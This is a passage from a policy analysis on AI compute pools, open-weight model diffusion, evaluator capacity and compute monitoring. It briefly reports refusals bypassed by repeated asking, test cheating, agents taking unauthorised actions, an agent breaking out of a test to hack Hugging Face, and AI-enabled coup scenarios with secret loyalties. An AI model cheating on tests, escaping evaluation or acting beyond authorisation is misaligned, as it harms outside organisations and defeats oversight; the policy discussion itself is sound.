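A developer permanently loses control over copies of a model that people have downloaded, so it cannot ban a criminal from using them or fix a weak safeguard in them. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

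AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 were as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Open-weight models were also much cheaper. One long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others.

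Estimates of the gap depend on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across many abilities in early 2026, and its October estimate for hacking was six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, so the longer estimate could be more accurate.

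A few months is not much time for hospitals and power companies to repair their software before criminals get similar tools. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the study).

### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

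Even if nobody stole or published any model weights, dangerous capabilities would spread as AI became cheaper. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives better performance for a given budget, which helps the largest developers too.

Suppose only a developer with $1 billion can train a model that finds serious software flaws. A few years later, a company with $50 million can do it, and later still a university. By then the largest developer has a stronger model. It therefore usually discovers new dangers first, and may be able to use its better model to protect others from weaker models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) similarly thinks open models threaten the leaders less than people suppose, because the leaders' models also keep getting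 cheaper at each level of ability.

The leading developers' advantage does not always help the defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of someone designing a toxic agent with a protein-prediction model, where even a somewhat stronger model may not easily find a cure. Some useful biology tools also need very little compute. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ floating-point operations to train. One H100 could do that in about three days, so limiting the number of frontier developers would not stop anyone from training a similar model.

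In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The decline slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later. If the cost of dangerous abilities follows the same path, using one would cost about a ninth as much after six months, which is also when an open-weight model is likely to have the same ability.

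These figures are for running models, not training them. Pilz and colleagues cite older estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled every two years, and that better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these would lower the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted posted prices of AI services fell much more slowly, roughly halving in a year.

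### How much a pool adds

These rates make it possible to compare a pool's discount with what happens anyway. The table shows how long the ordinary fall in costs would take to match a discount, on the generous assumption that the pool's saving on chips reduces the whole cost of AI by the same percentage:

| Discount | Running costs fall 13-fold a year | Training costs fall 3.6-fold a year | Posted prices halve each year |
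|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 30% | 7 weeks | 15 weeks | 25 weeks |

A 5% discount on chips would therefore bring dangerous capabilities to a pool's members a few weeks sooner at most. Even a 30% discount, like those the better medicine pools achieved, would bring them only a few months sooner, and a chip pool is unlikely to get that much during a shortage.

Combining budgets would make a much bigger difference. If ten countries put all their money into one laboratory, it could spend ten times as much on training as any of them alone. If costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a single country would have to wait about 22 months for them to fall tenfold.

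The danger added by another laboratory depends on how capable its model is and whether the weights are kept secure, stolen or released. If the model is a year behind the leaders, anyone can already download a better one, so even theft or open release would barely spread dangerous capabilities further. A laboratory that is only three months behind and keeps its weights secure still adds another chance of misjudgement and another target for thieves.

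The worst case is a well-funded laboratory that gets within three months of the frontier and publishes its model's weights. If other open-weight models are six months behind, that would halve the time defenders have to prepare. Europe's new laboratory, EFAI, is supposed to be open, but with its present budget it is unlikely to get that close with a general-purpose model. If its members raise the budget a lot, they should reconsider the promise of openness at the same time.

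A pool that only runs existing models would add even less risk. Some of its users might misuse them, but most could rent chips elsewhere, and the pool could screen its users. It might improve defence if it got hospitals and ministries early access to the best closed models, because defenders need that access to make use of the months before an open-weight model catches up.

### The case against a few developers

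Having more frontier developers may increase the risk of misuse and accidents, but having only a few is also dangerous because it concentrates power. Many governments find this second danger easier to see. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Even if five American companies compete fiercely for customers, the US government can give orders to all of them.

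In June 2026, a US order to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models led the company to suspend them for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A sixth American developer would have given a Japanese hospital little protection against a similar order, but a developer in Japan or Europe might have protected it.

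Brookings argues that countries such as Japan, South Korea and EU members could stay formally independent but lose control over the systems that run their industry, health care and defence. It does not expect them to match the United States, where private AI investment approached $286 billion in 2025, according to an estimate in Stanford's AI Index. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries would share what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing, while each kept control of how it used the results. They would concentrate on power grids, hospitals, railways and similar systems, where who controls the software matters even if a foreign product is cheaper.

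Governments could support this by promising to buy AI systems together. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 0.5% of that would match the €10 billion of public money in the gigafactory tender. Brookings prefers such promises to more subsidies, partly because companies would gain experience from early use. International trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, with exceptions for security. Joint buying would give new AI companies customers but would not necessarily create another frontier developer.

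Market power is currently a weaker part of the case. The price of a given ability has been falling 13-fold a year, which developers with a monopoly would not normally allow, and open-weight models limit what developers can charge. But Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use so many more tokens. If a few companies also kept their best models for themselves, low prices for older models would not help their rivals much.

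### Coups

The most serious argument is that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can stop it by refusing. Sufficiently capable AI could replace many of them. The researchers worry about AI that obeys one leader, AI with secret loyalties that nobody detects, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

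Having several independent developers should help most with exclusive access. Other laboratories could warn the public, help inspect a suspicious model or supply the people resisting, but they would have to be close behind the leader. A six-month lag may not matter much in an ordinary year, but it could be decisive if the leader were using AI to speed up its own research.

More developers also mean more people in a position to attempt a coup. A president is better placed to do so than most company executives, and a national laboratory might answer to the president. In a country with weak courts, citizens could be safer if their government had to rent its AI from abroad. A joint laboratory is less worrying because no single leader would command it, and staff from other member countries would probably notice a hidden loyalty built into its AI. Pools that want to disperse power should therefore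 prefer shared control to a separate laboratory for each government.

This argument deserves a lot of weight, even though nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI-enabled coup. An extra developer adds a few percentage points of risk in the simple model of harmful releases, while a successful coup could be very hard to reverse. But the argument only supports adding a developer that is both capable and independently controlled, which is much harder than adding just any developer.

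### New developers, same chips

Japan's Noetra project shows how limited that independence can be. Noetra is developing models for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations, and its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. On EuroHPC's scale, that equals around 200,000 H100s, about as much as the public share of all seven European gigafactories if they reach full size. Brookings supports the project but notes that its chips will still expose it to American law.

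The alternatives to Nvidia do not help much. Google's TPUs are a serious rival, but Google is also American and develops frontier models itself. Huawei is outside American control, but its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The US government may also object to a buyers' pool that seems to rival its own alliances. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft letter in which the State Department tells governments that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target is a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could cover an independent pool. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

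Still, a customer of Nvidia is less dependent on its supplier than a customer of Anthropic is, because it keeps the chips it already has. New developers outside the United States would therefore spread power somewhat, for about as long as their chips stay competitive.

Countries can get much of this protection without training a frontier model. Brookings suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback and jointly buying reserves of accelerators. A ministry with its own chips could switch to an open-weight model within days if it had prepared, losing a few months of AI progress rather than the whole service. This relies on developers continuing to publish their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, reports that Washington recently debated a ban and decided against it. Chips lose value quickly in storage, so a pool would do better to use its reserve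 and agree in advance which users would give up their computing time in an emergency.

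## What more developers would ask of regulators and evaluators

How much danger a new frontier developer adds depends partly on whether anyone competent checks its work. A pool that helps create a developer therefore creates more work for regulators and evaluators, who already have too few staff. The pool could make some of that work easier, because it knows where its chips are and who uses them.

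### Five kinds of work

Overseers have to find out who trains frontier models, test the models, inspect the security around them, investigate incidents and enforce the rules. They do part of each job once for everybody and repeat the rest for each developer:

| Job | Done once for everybody | Repeated for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding developers | Setting a threshold, estimating who has the chips | Checking what each one declares |
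| Testing models | Designing the tests | Arranging access, running tests, reading the results |
| Inspecting security | Writing the standard | Visiting every site |
| Investigating incidents | Running a reporting channel | Nearly all of the investigation |
| Enforcing rules | Guidance and the first test cases | Each later case |

Finding developers probably takes fewer resources than regulators' other jobs. A developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the EU's AI Office without delay, according to EUbusiness. The office can compare these notifications with outside estimates of who has enough compute.

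Testing is easier to share. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. However, UK AISI found cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability. The score alone may be misleading, so someone has to read what each model did.

The cost of security inspections depends more on the number of sites than on the number of developers. If ten countries train one model together and each runs its own copy, evaluators have one model to test but ten sites to inspect. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A new laboratory would have to reach that level without the leading developers' experience or budgets.

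Testing can itself cause incidents that need investigating. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. An investigator needs access to the records and engineers of the developer concerned, so one investigation does little to shorten the next.

### Forty people and thirty companies

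Among the twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The AI Office enforces this requirement. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

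The safety unit may have grown since. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But in October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put the unit at about 40 people. The new staff may work elsewhere in the office or not have started yet.

The office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these powers as meant for cases that technical discussions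 with the developer fail to settle.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The safety unit therefore has little more than one person for each company, though only some of them make models that pose systemic risk. Colleagues elsewhere in the office can help with legal and copyright questions.

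Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even that may not be enough, because if the office reached 160 by 2028, it would have between 0.5 and 1.5 staff for each model that Kumar and Manning expect to be above the EU's threshold by then.

A new developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model also gives the AI Office two things to supervise, the chatbot and the model. Since July 2026 the office has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

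The EU AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, though according to Mätzler it has since appointed the adviser. People who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one, and each new lab competes for them too.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded for testing but has less legal power. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before release with developers' permission. It tested over 30 systems in two years, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied could act on their own findings.

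The United States hosts most frontier developers but has no comprehensive federal AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the government revoked its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Existing agencies and state laws fill part of the gap.

### When the law stops before the release

More staff would not solve every problem. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post.

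The EU AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and formally asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

This gap could be especially important for a publicly funded laboratory. A company with investors has to release something fairly soon, while a research laboratory with five years of public money might train and test powerful models for a long time before releasing one. A pool could close the gap for its own users by requiring them in its contracts to report incidents during testing.

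### Evaluator time when the field doubles

Suppose a testing institute has 100 technical staff who each work 220 days a year, or 22,000 staff days. Designing tests and other shared work takes 10,000 of those days, regardless of the number of developers. Each developer adds another 600 days, because evaluators have to negotiate access, set up secure connections and learn the developer's software. Each developer releases three models a year, and the institute divides its remaining time equally among all the models.

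| Developers | Models a year | Days left for each model | Staff needed to keep 600 days per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 600 | 100 |
| 6 | 18 | 467 | 111 |
| 10 | 30 | 200 | 155 |

The staff total and the 15 models a year are close to the British institute's own figures, but the other numbers are guesses. In this example, doubling the number of developers cuts the time for each model by two-thirds. That time falls by more than half because the institute also spends twice as long arranging access. To keep testing as thoroughly as before, the institute needs only 55% more staff, because it doesn't have to design its tests twice.

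Releases that coincide would strain evaluators more than the average workload suggests. If an institute has four weeks with a model before release, 600 person-days of work will occupy 30 people, and three releases in the same month would occupy 90. Evaluators would reasonably test the leaders' models first, so a newcomer's model might get only a quick check even though its developer has the least experience.

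The 11 extra people needed for a sixth developer would cost about £7 million a year at the British institute's budget per technical employee. Anthropic spends roughly that much on compute in two hours. A pool that can afford a frontier laboratory can easily pay for its evaluation, though recruiting 11 suitable people may be harder than paying them.

Some entrants would also be less work for evaluators than others. If a developer publishes its weights, evaluators can test the model without negotiating access, though usually too late to prevent a harmful release. If five national laboratories merge into one, evaluators will negotiate one access agreement instead of five.

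### Screening users in Europe's gigafactories

The EU's tender for AI gigafactories shows how a buyer can get some oversight along with its computing time. EuroHPC JU's rules require each operator to screen everyone who asks for access. The screening covers all of the facility's capacity, including the part that the public buyers don't pay for, and explicitly extends to capacity that hyperscalers resell to their own customers.

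The facility's public governance body must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU organisation if the agreement might threaten the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests. The Council of the European Union gives seats on this body to the Commission and to the states that fund the facility. The body must also approve major changes to the facility's ownership, finances or purpose. It regularly monitors which types of users have access and how well the screening works.

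Suppose Amazon reserves 30,000 chips and rents some of them to a start-up in Singapore. The gigafactory's operator has to make sure the start-up goes through screening, even though the start-up is Amazon's customer. It is less clear whether the governance body must approve Amazon's contract with the start-up, or only the operator's contract with Amazon. EuroHPC should settle this before the first facility opens, because companies could otherwise use resale to avoid the approval rule.

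The screening rules are unusually broad, but they mainly cover who the users are. An operator could approve a respectable European company without learning that it plans to train a dangerous model. Since anchor customers can run their own part of the facility, the operator may know that one of them has 10,000 chips but not what it is running on them. Users have good reasons to want this privacy, and EuroHPC promises them exclusive control of their models and data.

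The governance body's monitoring power is fairly weak too. If it finds the screening is poor, it may suggest further measures. The operator must send EuroHPC an audit report every January, but the regulation requires data only on the EU's own computing time, which is a small part of the total. A year is also a long time between reports, because a facility with 40,000 H100e could pass the EU's training threshold in about a week at the chip speed assumed earlier for Grok-3.

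The gigafactories would be much more useful to the AI Office if their hosting contracts required operators to report any customer that uses more than, say, 5,000 chips together for a week. The office would not learn the content of the work from these reports, but it would know whom to ask. Very large training runs on public computing time are already easier to notice, because the public buyers have to ask the operator to reserve one undivided block of chips.

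### Cloud companies, chip registries and inspectors

A pool's rules cover only its own facilities, but several researchers have proposed ways to monitor compute more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and only two would require compute providers to check their customers' identities.

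| Who or what watches | What they can observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Developers that own their chips, and usually the content of the work |
| A chip registry | Who owns each new chip and where it should be | Older or smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| International inspectors | Hardware, records and security at declared sites | Undeclared sites and countries that refuse entry |
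| Satellites | Large data centres | Small sites and all activity indoors |

Oversight through cloud companies would reach OpenAI and Anthropic, which have rented most of their compute, but not Google or Meta, which own theirs. A customer could also split a job between several providers to stay below a reporting threshold, unless the providers share their records. The new American limits on renting chips already require some providers to find out who owns their customers, and oversight could build on those checks.

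However, some cloud companies compete with their customers. A new laboratory that rents from Google would have a rival reporting on its training runs. The reports should therefore go straight to a regulator and contain as little as possible. Belfield describes one way to do this, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is busy but not what it is computing.

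A registry is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and their components. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI relied on public information and looked only for the largest sites, so governments could do considerably better. A pool's chips would be among the easiest to register because its contracts already list its sites and members.

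Inspectors can see the most, because they can examine the hardware, compare it with usage reports and ask a developer to repeat part of a declared training run. But they still need to know where the data centres are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

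At the same chip speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold in about a month and California's in under ten months, but would need more than three and a half years to repeat Grok-3's training run. A hidden site of this size could therefore train a model that the law treats as dangerous, but not one near the present frontier. For now, overseers can find almost any frontier developer if they are willing to look, but gaining access to it is harder.

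Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately considered only what is technically possible, and the politics are less encouraging. In September 2026 Finland and Norway called for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed the call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The EU backs the proposal, but its technology chief acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation, according to Uuk.

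A weaker form of cooperation has made more progress. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that governments and large AI companies pledged in Paris in November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Shared warnings would save evaluators some duplicated work, but a pledge doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

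### Customer, promoter and inspector

A government that buys from a developer, promotes it and inspects it may be too lenient. The European Commission is close to this position. It helps pay for computing time in the gigafactories and sits on their governance bodies. It and seven member states also launched EFAI, the new joint laboratory. According to the Commission, its AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and promotes European AI.

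Suppose EFAI trains a model above the EU's threshold and evaluators find a serious flaw a week before ministers are due to present it. The AI Office would have to decide whether to delay a project that its own institution had championed. If it let the launch go ahead, outsiders would have less reason to trust that decision. American companies would also complain if the office fined them and spared EFAI.

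The EU has recognised a similar problem among suppliers. If a chipmaker belongs to the consortium that runs a gigafactory, the contract must include stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Commission should accept comparable safeguards for itself. At a minimum, someone outside the Commission should test EFAI's models and publish the main findings. The British institute could do this well, since Britain is not one of EFAI's founders.

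However, fully separating promotion from regulation can remove a reason for countries to accept inspection. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the International Atomic Energy Agency still does both. Many countries accept its inspectors partly because membership also brings technical help. Belfield wants an international AI agency that would also do both, sharing the benefits of AI and checking that countries follow safety rules.

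This bargain would suit a pool well. A country such as Kenya has little reason to invite inspectors if it gets nothing in return, but it might admit them in exchange for 2,000 accelerators. The people who decide who gets chips should still be separate from those who judge whether a model is safe, because otherwise an inspector who reports a problem may be shutting down a colleague's project.

### Rules that bind only newcomers

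A pool could require anyone who uses its chips to submit to outside testing before release, allow regular security inspections and report incidents promptly. These conditions would bind a new laboratory that depends on the pool, but OpenAI doesn't need the pool and could ignore them.

At full size, the seven gigafactories would have about a tenth of the compute that the five leading American developers were already using at the end of 2025. Even if every gigafactory enforced excellent rules, nearly all frontier training would take place elsewhere. The international monitoring body has the same weakness. If only countries without a frontier developer join, its inspectors will mostly visit laboratories that are trying to catch up.

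This is unfair to newcomers, but that isn't a good reason to drop the conditions. A pool is responsible for the risks it helps create, including those from a new laboratory with poor security. Newcomers should also be able to afford compliance, which Belfield argues would be a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Ten extra security and testing staff at €150,000 each would cost EFAI €1.5 million a year, about 1% of its promised private funding.

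Delay could hurt newcomers more than the direct cost. If a laboratory has to wait three months for overworked evaluators while its rivals release models freely, it will lose much of the time in which its model is competitive. The pool should therefore pay for enough evaluators before it imposes the rule. It should also expect some promising developers to choose a private cloud company if its conditions take too long to meet, which would leave the pool with less influence over them.

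Ordinary law is a better way to bind established developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. Belfield would go further and let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This would bind both leaders and newcomers, but it would need the US government's cooperation.

Many of a pool's members will want to use the leaders' models, which gives the pool one way to influence the leaders without Washington's help. It could buy access only to models that independent evaluators had tested before release, much as UN agencies buy only vaccines that WHO has approved. The EU could start with the ready-made models it will buy through the gigafactories. This condition would apply equally to OpenAI and EFAI.

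The leaders might respond by giving the pool better safety documents and changing nothing else. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply full safety documents only where customers demand them. They also cite the opposite view, that the EU's code of practice covers the model itself and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for testing before release. If evaluators find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it for European hospitals, it has little reason to leave the flaw in the version it sells to everyone else.
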